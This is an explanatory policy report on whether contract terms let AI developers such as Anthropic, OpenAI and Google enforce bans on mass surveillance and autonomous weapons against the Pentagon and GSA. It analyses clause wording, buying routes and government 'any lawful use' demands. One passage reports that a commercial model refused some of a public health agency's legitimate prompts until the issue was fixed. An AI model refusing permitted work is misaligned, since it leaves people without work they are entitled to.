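# Whether contract clauses can enforce AI developers' use restrictions on government buyers

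## How governments buy AI and what a use restriction is

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids the buyer from using a product in certain ways. Some companies that develop large AI models ask governments to accept such terms. The best-known restrictions prohibit mass surveillance of a country's own people and weapons that kill without human control. Developers often call these their "red lines". Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that negotiators now settle such matters in contracts, while legislatures and international bodies have produced few binding rules.

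A use restriction in a government contract can be enforced only if someone would notice an official using the model in a forbidden way and could do something about it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, especially the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

### The parties and the three buying routes

A government purchase of AI involves up to three parties. The developer, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI, Google or xAI, trains and owns the model. The agency is the part of the government that uses it. Often there is also an integrator, a company that builds the developer's model into a system it sells to the government.

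US agencies ordinarily buy AI through a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that agencies most often buy AI like ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. Under the FAR's *Computer software* provision, agencies acquire commercial software with the licences that the public customarily gets, to the extent that those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. The next paragraph of the rule, in the copy that FindLaw publishes, limits the government to the rights specified in the licence.

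An agency can buy AI under the FAR in several ways. It can order from a price list that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body, has negotiated for all agencies, in which case it inherits GSA's terms. It can switch on an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, in software it already licenses, and the terms of the existing licence carry over. Or it can negotiate its own contract from scratch. This gives the agency the most say over the terms, but it is slow, and Tillipman notes that agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

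The Pentagon can also buy AI through an other transaction agreement (OT), which is not governed by the FAR. Congress created the relevant type of OT for prototypes. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines a prototype project broadly enough to include a pilot of commercial technology, so a model that is already on sale can qualify. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may award the same company a production contract without a new competition. Within the limits of federal law, the two sides write an OT's terms themselves, rather than starting with the standard clauses and dispute procedure that come with a FAR contract.

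The Pentagon used OTs for its main agreements with AI developers. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and it can legally commit far less. The Pentagon had announced OpenAI's award a month before the others, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government committed just under $2 million of it at signature. The committed amount was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement database entry that bears the agreement's number, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. OpenAI's ceiling is therefore a poor guide to what either side would have lost by leaving the agreement.

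The remaining route is through an integrator's product, and it may be the most important one for military use. In the same announcement, CDAO listed several platforms that already gave Pentagon staff access to commercial models, including Ask Sage, Advana and the Maven Smart System. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company, since November 2024, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. On this route, the agency signs a contract with the integrator and the integrator signs one with the developer, so the developer may have no contract with the agency.

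One company can sell to the government through every route at once. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had its prototype OT with the Pentagon, reached classified networks through Palantir, and announced an agreement with GSA to supply all three branches of government. These arrangements involved several documents with different signatories, and a restriction in one did not automatically appear in the others.

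### One misuse under each route

Suppose an army office wants a model to summarise letters from the public. The developer's rules forbid customers from building files on private citizens. Some months later, an analyst loads a year of letters and asks the model for a file on every writer.

If the office bought the model under a commercial FAR contract, and the licence included the developer's rules, the office has broken a promise to the developer, and the developer has a complaint against the office itself.

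Under an OT, the outcome depends on what the agreement says. If the negotiators wrote the ban into it, the developer is in the same position as before. If they agreed that the army could use the model for all lawful purposes and left out the developer's rules, the dossiers break no promise to the developer, as long as they are legal. The army never accepted those rules, even though they are still on the developer's website.

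When the office uses the model through an integrator's product, the integrator has promised the developer that nobody will use the model to build files on citizens, but the office has made its promises only to the integrator. If the office builds such files and the integrator copied the ban into its contract with the army, the office is in breach of that contract, but the developer has to persuade the integrator to act against its own customer. If the integrator did not copy the ban, the office has broken no contract, and the integrator may be in breach for something it did not do and perhaps never knew about. Tillipman (2026) notes more generally in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that using an integrator divides rights and restrictions among several contracts, so the developer's agreement with the government may not settle how anyone uses the model in the field.

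Government contracts move clauses down such a chain through flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put the government's clause into its subcontracts. A use restriction has to go the other way, from the supplier at the bottom to the agency at the top, and it reaches the agency only if the integrator is willing to ask its customer to accept it.

### How an acceptable use policy becomes a contract term

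The developer's rules in the example are an acceptable use policy, the industry's term for the rules a developer publishes for all customers, covering anything from fraud to weapons. The policy binds a government only if the contract incorporates it.

In a commercial purchase under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the seller's use policy becomes part of the contract almost by default, because negotiations start from the seller's standard terms, which usually include it. Tillipman concludes that a vendor's limits on government use are a normal result of buying commercial products on commercial terms, not a special demand by AI companies. Similarly, if GSA accepted the policy in the master agreement for its price list, agencies that order from the list generally cannot override it. But the FAR's preference for customary licences does not apply where a licence conflicts with federal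 law or fails to meet the government's needs, and an agency that wants a model for a use the policy forbids can argue that the policy does not meet those needs. For purchases outside GSA's list, the FAR's *Commercial computer software* provision also requires the contract to specifically address the government's rights to use the software, which gives every negotiator an occasion to raise the restrictions.

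No default rule makes a developer's usage policy part of an other transaction (OT) agreement, so the policy applies only if the parties include it. Since January 2026, Pentagon negotiators have been under orders to obtain "any lawful use" language instead.

Anthropic's policy is an example of the integrator route. The company wrote an addendum for government users that dropped some of the civilian restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In a later ruling in the same lawsuit, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the Pentagon's "platform partners agreed" to this policy. Those partners are the integrators. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, similarly wrote of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime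 contractor". If these descriptions are right, the integrators made the promise to Anthropic, and what the Pentagon itself had promised depended on its contracts with them.

A list of intended uses is easy to confuse with a use restriction. Tillipman reports Anthropic's statement that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were never among the use cases in its Pentagon contracts. Leaving a use off the list is weaker than banning it, because the buyer may not have promised to stay within the list.

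The other is a technical limit. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency had not broken any contract, and Anthropic worked with it and outside partners to fix the problem. Such a refusal works whether or not anyone has promised anything. The policy for Pentagon work was different because no technical limit enforced it. The court called it "a purely contractual limit", meaning that it depended entirely on the promise and the consequences of breaking it.

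### Clauses that bind the seller and clauses that bind the buyer

Most knowledge about enforcing government contracts comes from clauses that bind the seller. The standard defence cybersecurity clause, for instance, requires contractors to protect sensitive information with a set list of controls. The government writes such clauses and benefits from them, and it can ask to see the contractor's records and refuse to pay.

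Under the statute on prototype OTs, for example, an agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million must include a clause that lets the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, examine the records of any party and of anyone else who takes part in the work. The statute makes exceptions for companies new to government audits, and the Pentagon can waive the requirement if it notifies Congress. The statute does not give the company a right to examine how the agency uses what it bought.

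Use restrictions bind the buyer. Software sellers routinely limit where and in which industries customers may use a product, and who may use it. When an agency accepts such a restriction, the company is the one relying on the promise, and any breach would happen inside a government office, possibly on a classified network. An integrator is in both positions, because it buys from the developer and sells to the agency.

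The long record of audits, false statements and penalties under the cybersecurity clauses is the best available evidence on how well contract promises are kept and enforced in defence work. But the government enforces those clauses against contractors, whereas a developer would have to enforce a use restriction against the government. If contractors often broke promises to a customer with auditors and prosecutors, a developer with neither can hardly expect to do better against the government. Where the government did catch a contractor, it may have used powers that no developer has.

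### The disagreement over who decides

Anthropic defended use restrictions to the Pentagon partly by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", so a use could be legal and still do the harm the law was meant to prevent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. On this view, a restriction is a condition of sale that the buyer is free to refuse.

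The government responds that companies should not have authority over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" having a "veto power". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can do much about a company's usage policy. There is also a practical objection. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a commander cannot plan around a critical supplier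 that keeps control over lawful military uses.

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that the law applies whatever the contract says and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree over uses that are lawful, or that the government believes are lawful, but that the developer thinks its product should not serve. The district court called this a question of public policy and declined to settle it. Whether such a restriction can be enforced is a separate question. The less enforceable the clause is, the less reason the government has to fear a private veto, and the weaker the developer's claim to have kept its product out of certain uses.

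### What a clause needs to be enforced

Suppose a small firm rents out vans, and its rental form forbids customers to drive them off paved roads. Five conditions must hold for that rule to change how customers drive.

- **A testable standard.** "Off paved roads" is something a stranger could check against a map. "Drive responsibly" would leave the firm and the customer arguing about words.
- **Someone who can observe the conduct.** The van is out of the owner's sight all weekend, so the firm needs a tracker, or at least a bent axle on Monday morning.
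- **A reason to report it.** The friend in the passenger seat saw everything and has no motive to ring the firm.
- **A forum to judge it.** If the customer denies it all, a small-claims court can hear both of them and reach a decision that binds the customer.
- **A sanction.** The firm keeps the deposit and bills for the axle, and the total has to be more than the detour was worth.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the restriction on the form can't be enforced. A perfect tracker is useless if no court will hear the case, and a large deposit protects nothing if nobody learns where the van went. Because strength in one condition doesn't make up for the absence of another, an AI use restriction has to be tested against each of the five separately.

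The van firm also has advantages that a developer may lack. It wrote the form, it holds the deposit, and a customer who resents losing the deposit cannot do the firm much harm. A government can insist on its own wording, control who sees the system in use, and punish a supplier in ways that no van customer could.

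## What the published restrictions on military use say

Whether a restriction sets a testable standard depends on its exact wording, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a full Pentagon contract. OpenAI has posted several clauses of its agreement. For Anthropic's terms, the public has the company's statements, court papers and accounts of the negotiations. For Google's terms, the public has a few sentences that reporters obtained.

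### Anthropic's two prohibitions

An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare "hard limits" and said neither affected current operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). An official who uses Claude for either purpose violates the ban even if the use is legal, and the Pentagon can't remove the bans by changing its own policy.

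To prove a breach of the weapons ban, Anthropic would presumably have to show that a weapon running on Claude killed someone without a person making the decision. The surveillance ban is harder to test because it doesn't specify a number for "mass." *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that domestic mass surveillance is not a standard term in American law and that outsiders do not know how the parties defined it. A judge would have to decide how many Americans must be surveilled for the ban to apply, but not what the Constitution allows.

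It is also uncertain where the bans appeared. According to thezvi, who relies partly on private sources, Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon contained both bans. Anthropic has publicly made the weaker claim that the two uses were never among the contract's use cases.

In the talks that failed in February 2026, the Pentagon offered to affirm that it would keep human oversight of the system and the ability to override or disable it, "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered that phrase a loophole, since the Pentagon could decide that an override was not appropriate for a particular weapon. By the end, thezvi reports, the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans.

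### OpenAI's clauses, phrase by phrase

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026 and posted parts of it the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language on the same page is narrower than these red lines, which sound as absolute as Anthropic's bans.

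The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". To establish a breach, OpenAI would have to show that a use was illegal or that it departed from the "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which the clause does not identify. The Pentagon's lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is legal. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", with any dispute procedure following months or years later.

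Government lawyers have approved broad surveillance in the past. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, recalls that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision on business records. He also cites Justice Department memos from 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance, which officials treated as the law until the government revoked them. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes a post about OpenAI's text in which Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, made the same point, writing that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years "had a legal memo".

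As Tillipman explained in Washington Technology, OpenAI could not ordinarily sue over other people's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But if the contract repeats the legal requirement, OpenAI can at least complain that the Pentagon broke a promise to the company.

The weapons clause forbids the Pentagon from letting the system direct an autonomous weapon on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon therefore breaches the clause only if the model directed a weapon by itself and a law, regulation, or policy required human control of that weapon in that situation.

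The second fact would be difficult to establish. The main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. When the Pentagon reissued it, Michael Horowitz, the official presenting it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by deciding to launch a weapon that later picks its own targets. A Pentagon lawyer could then conclude that no policy requires human control of that weapon, in which case the clause does not forbid the use. The Pentagon both writes the policy and judges whether it has complied. The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same limit, since it covers only decisions that already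 need a human's approval under the same authorities.

Under the February text, intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs intelligence collection. The text also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents). Nearly every government programme has some constraint, such as a stated purpose or a date for deleting the data. Only monitoring with no real limits would therefore be a breach, and the Pentagon would be the first to judge whether its limits were real. According to Glover, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said this sort of wording is "not a complete prohibition" and leaves the company's leaders room to manoeuvre.

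After a public backlash, OpenAI announced additions on 2 March. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to conduct domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercial personal data. OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's on one point because it omits the word "mass", so spying on a single American could be a breach.

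The ban begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which could have two meanings. They may add weight to the ban, in which case a legal surveillance programme could still break the contract. Or they may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the Pentagon would initially decide what the ban covers. Tillipman favours the second reading because the rest of the published text also defines its limits through laws that the Pentagon interprets. The sentence about commercial data is some evidence for the first reading, because the government regards buying such data as legal, and there would have been little reason to mention it in a ban on illegal surveillance alone.

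"Intentionally" makes a breach depend on the user's purpose. Two analysts could run the same search and get the same list of Americans, but only the one who set out to find Americans would have broken the term. To prove that purpose, OpenAI would need something like a written order or a prompt that named an American. The Pentagon holds the orders and is the first to describe what a search was for. Laperruque notes that agencies generally justify surveillance of Americans under Executive Order 12333 as incidental, even when they know in advance that they will collect Americans' data. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" without a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products, or procedures for handling them.

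One of the March terms is much easier to test. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service, and whether the NSA has an account is a question of fact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said their use would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But OpenAI did not publish the clause, if there is one, and Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another Pentagon office run a task on its behalf.

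### Whether the contract fixes today's rules

If the limits depend on law and policy, the government can loosen them by changing either. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its systems must stay within current standards even if the rules change.

The only date in OpenAI's published text that could tie the restrictions to a particular version of a rule is in the citation of Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023". The years attached to the statutes are part of their names. Congress has amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 many times, and OpenAI can hardly have meant the 1978 wording. The text calls other laws and directives "applicable", which more naturally means whatever applies on the day of use.

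On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI (Freedberg 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. A new version would presumably cancel the 2023 directive, as that one cancelled the 2012 version.

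Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the update might shorten the testing of autonomous weapons, and he asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it did (Gallego, 2026). OpenAI's claim is strongest on testing, because the sentence on testing contains the dated reference. Two parties can agree to keep following a cancelled document. If OpenAI and the Pentagon did so here, the Pentagon would have to test any weapon that uses OpenAI's model to the 2023 standard, even after dropping that standard for other weapons. Fielding such a weapon on the shorter schedule would be a breach, and the proof would be in the Pentagon's test records.

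The result is different if the new directive reduces the human role. The weapons clause applies where policy "requires human control", but it doesn't give a date for that policy. It most naturally means the policy in force when the weapon is used, so if the policy required less human control, the clause would restrict less. Even if OpenAI persuaded a judge that the 2023 directive still governed, it would be relying on a document that bans no type of weapon. The freeze is therefore most plausible for testing and least helpful for the red line on autonomous weapons.

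Tillipman concluded in Washington Technology that the published excerpt gives the claim "limited support". Whether the claim holds depends on whether the contract adopts these authorities as they stood on a stated date or as later amended, and OpenAI has not released that language. thezvi also sees a case for the claim as it applies to the directive, but not to the surveillance paragraph.

### A search of bought location data

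The two companies' wordings can be compared using a realistic case. An analyst at a military command, outside the intelligence agencies, has phone-app location records that the command bought from a data broker, and the records include Americans. US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans.

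The table gives the likely result for three searches that the analyst might ask a model to run.

| Search | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI's February text | With the March additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find phones that visited a militant camp abroad; a few turn out to belong to Americans | Probably no breach | Breach only if unlawful | Probably no breach, because the analyst was not looking for Americans |
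| List every phone that was at a mosque in Tulsa on one day | Probably a breach, depending on what "mass" means | Breach only if unlawful | Disputed |
| Follow one named American's phone for a month | Probably no breach, because one person is not "mass" | Breach only if unlawful | Breach, on the ordinary meaning of "tracking" |

The companies differ most clearly on the mosque search. Anthropic's ban does not depend on whether the search is legal. The Pentagon could argue that searching a single building on a single day is not "mass" surveillance. Anthropic could answer that the model had to go through everybody's records to make the list, and that the company had refused to allow this kind of analysis in the negotiations.

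Under OpenAI's February text, the only question is legality, which remains unsettled. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. The executive branch has never published its legal justification for buying similar data without one, and no independent court has reviewed the practice, according to Laperruque. The phrase "unconstrained monitoring" would not help OpenAI much either, because a search for one place on one day is clearly constrained.

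The March additions mention bought data directly. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, plays an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for ways around them. He first argues that the contract cites FISA, where "surveillance" has a technical meaning, roughly the interception of communications, so searching records that the government has bought would not be surveillance. He then argues that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, which a single search does not do. Finally, he notes that the text reads "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", which is weaker than "this limitation prohibits".

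Carson's first step matches the government's long-standing position, as Laperruque describes it, that only collecting data counts as surveillance and that deliberately looking up an American in an existing database does not. However, the March text also covers the "use" of commercial data, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on interception alone. Even so, a hostile lawyer could concede that following a phone for a month is tracking and still defend the mosque search. Carson thought the addition was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because current law lets intelligence agencies freely analyse purchased data on Americans.

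OpenAI replies that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any, and that the contract makes this explicit. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, objected that critics treat one usage clause as the only protection Americans have against mass surveillance. In the post that Glover quotes, she argued that the law already prevents the worst outcomes and that OpenAI's safety stack, the classifiers and refusals it runs around the model, is often more reliable than a contract clause.

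The claim that the Pentagon considers all mass domestic surveillance illegal is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic talks. If it did, Anthropic's exception would not have ruled out anything the Pentagon thought it could legally do. Laperruque infers that the government thinks some of this surveillance is legal. That doesn't quite follow, since the Pentagon also objected on principle to a supplier setting limits, but thezvi's account that the talks ended over bulk data on Americans supports the inference. OpenAI may also be reluctant to challenge the Pentagon's interpretation of its own powers. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to Tillipman.

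### Google, xAI and the later signers

Google amended its existing Pentagon contract in April 2026 to allow classified use for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, the amended contract names two uses that the system is not meant for and "should not" serve: mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons, which includes choosing their targets. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

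Google's text is the weakest of the three. It says "should not", which in a contract usually reads as advice, whereas "shall not" creates a duty. The last phrase may also qualify both uses, in which case the Pentagon could carry out domestic mass surveillance as long as it considered the oversight appropriate. OpenAI's contract at least contains a prohibition. Google would have to persuade a judge that its own text is one, and then that no reasonable official could have called the oversight appropriate. The Information reported during the negotiations that Google itself had proposed the language about "appropriate" oversight. Anthropic's lawyers had refused a similar word.

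Other terms weaken Google's position further. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Much less is public about the others. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes Google's language as similar to the language in the Pentagon's March deals with OpenAI and xAI, but xAI's wording is not public. Altman predicted to his staff that xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want", but a competitor's guess is not evidence of what xAI signed. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with seven AI companies. The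 announcement does not show whether any of the seven obtained a restriction that goes beyond the law.

### What the unpublished text could change

A definition of "surveillance" elsewhere in OpenAI's contract could confirm or refute Carson's reading. A clause on which terms take priority would show whether "all lawful purposes" overrides the limits that follow it. The contract may also name someone to settle disputes about its meaning, or leave that to the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the March additions are in force. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at the time that the parties had agreed to them but not formally signed them, and later copies of OpenAI's page show no further update. When a reporter asked for specific contract language that month, OpenAI's spokesperson sent links to Altman's public statements, according to The Intercept (2026).

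The Intercept has since obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Many of the pages are heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* in September that they include one contract on OpenAI's classified deployment, and that the government had not yet produced the equivalents for the other three companies.

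The release also started an argument about what OpenAI had signed. One version of its contract, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that number. OpenAI replied that the released text was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the phrase. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that none of the pages was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon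 needed more time to investigate. Even if OpenAI did accept the phrase, the agreement it announced three weeks after the 6 February signing may have replaced it.

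## Standard government clauses that override a developer's terms

Even a precisely worded restriction can have no effect if another document in the same contract outranks it. A purchase from GSA's price list, for example, combines GSA's clauses, the agency's order and usually the vendor's standard licence. The law firm Wiley described this as typical practice in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

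### The ordinary rules on commercial licences

The FAR requires a commercial licence to be consistent with federal law, so some terms are removed automatically. For example, many standard licences make the customer cover the vendor's legal costs if a third party sues. A federal agency generally can't promise that, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. That term has no effect, but the rest of the licence still applies.

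A ban on surveillance doesn't stop applying in this way, because an agency can lawfully agree to use a product less widely than the law allows, just as it can agree to a limit of 500 users. To avoid the ban, the agency has to negotiate it out of the licence or rely on the order of precedence.

An order of precedence determines which document in a contract controls when two conflict. In the government's standard commercial terms, the schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the agency is buying, ranks first, and the vendor's licence ranks lower. Suppose the schedule lists 500 accounts and the licence forbids the customer to build files on private citizens. Officials can comply with both, so the ban still applies. If the schedule also allowed the agency to use the model for any lawful purpose, it would conflict with the ban wherever building such files is lawful, and the schedule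 would take precedence.

The government can therefore override the parts of developers' policies it dislikes with one broad sentence that ranks high enough in the contract, instead of striking them out of each policy. In 2026, both the Pentagon and GSA tried to make such a sentence standard.

### The Pentagon's order of January 2026

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On the memo's wording, this is a requirement, so the Pentagon shouldn't use a model whose use policy limits lawful military work, even if the model is better in other respects. By contrast, Hegseth made fast delivery of new models a "primary procurement criterion", which a buyer can weigh against other things.

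Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. That includes contracts with integrators as well as with developers, so the language could override a restriction that a developer had asked an integrator to pass on to the department.

The memo is an instruction to officials and changes nothing for a company until that company signs a contract with the new language. OpenAI and Google accepted such language before the deadline, but Anthropic refused it.

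The Pentagon has been less strict about usage constraints than the memo requires. OpenAI's March ban on intentional domestic surveillance is such a constraint, if it is in force and covers lawful surveillance. Google's sentence on surveillance and autonomous weapons is weak, but a contract that followed the memo would not include it. These individual deals with prominent developers are good evidence of what the Pentagon demands from such companies. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary software contracts with an AI feature, which the order also appears to cover.

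The memo could also affect OpenAI's weapons clause, whose reach depends partly on department policy, including Directive 3000.09. Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute. If the board waived the directive's requirements for a particular weapon, the clause might no longer cover that weapon, even though nobody had amended the contract or the directive. This is a possible reading of the board's powers, but the memo doesn't mention the directive, and the board isn't known to have used its powers this way.

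### GSA's March draft

GSA's clause is numbered 552.239-7001 in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), which adds GSA's own rules to the FAR. GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to its price-list contracts that spring. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The timing suggests a connection, but the draft's heading is dated February 2026, so GSA may have started work before the talks ended.

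GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. An acceptable use policy is discretionary in this sense, since no law requires a developer to have one.

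The ban on refusals would have affected the developer's software as well as its legal terms. A developer can train a model to refuse, which puts the refusal in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or run a separate classifier that blocks a request before the model answers. GSA wrote that the ban did not require retraining or changes to the weights. A developer can switch off a classifier without doing either, so the draft would presumably have required that. The draft contradicted itself on refusals that come from training, because the system was not allowed to refuse but the government could not make the developer retrain it.

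GSA's clause was to count as part of the schedule, which ranks first in the contract's order of precedence, and to override any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or a "Service Provider". That term covered any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system without being a party to the contract, such as a developer whose model an integrator resells. The contractor was responsible for the service provider's compliance with the clause.

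This would have put integrators in a difficult position, because a contract between GSA and an integrator can't cancel the integrator's promise to a developer. If the developer insisted on its ban, the integrator would have had to break one of its two contracts, persuade the developer to give way, or stop selling the model to the government.

If the army office with the letters from the public had ordered its model from GSA's price list under the March draft, the licence would have overridden the developer's ban on files about private citizens. The developer would have had no grounds to complain as long as the files were lawful, and it could not have used a classifier to block the request.

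The draft allowed the agency and the contractor to agree, for a particular order, to revise the paragraph that contained the licence and the ban on refusals. A developer could therefore have restored its restriction with the agency's consent. But it would have had to ask each agency to do this, whereas in an ordinary commercial purchase the agency has to ask for the restriction to be removed.

### Objections and the June draft

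Companies objected quickly. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes complaints about the clause's scope, the unlimited licence and the informal way GSA was making the rule. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* warned contractors that the clause would override their commercial licence terms. GSA extended the comment period from 20 March to 3 April and left the clause out of that spring's update to the price list.

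GSA (2026) published a new draft on 17 June, saying that the issue was complex and that it wanted comments before deciding how to proceed. The new draft dropped the licence for any lawful purpose. According to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), another Wiley alert, it would let the government use the system only within the purpose and scope of the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions, including a cap on some of the contractor's costs and a duty on the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause.

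A licence limited to the contract's purpose could help a developer more than a list of intended uses, because any use outside that purpose would be unlicensed. The army office bought a tool to summarise letters, and using it to build a file on each letter writer arguably falls outside that purpose.

The protection depends on how the agency describes its purchase. A description such as "summarising correspondence" would exclude the files, but "general AI assistance for staff" would exclude very little. The agency usually writes the description, and will choose a broad one if it wants flexibility.

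The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. PSC (2026) still asked GSA to clarify the clause's scope, narrow the government's ownership of data and intellectual property, and allow more time for compliance. According to Alston & Bird's summary of a listening session in July, participants again objected that the clause would override standard commercial licence terms. The narrower licence had removed one source of conflict with those terms, but GSA had kept the rule that its clause would take precedence in any conflict.

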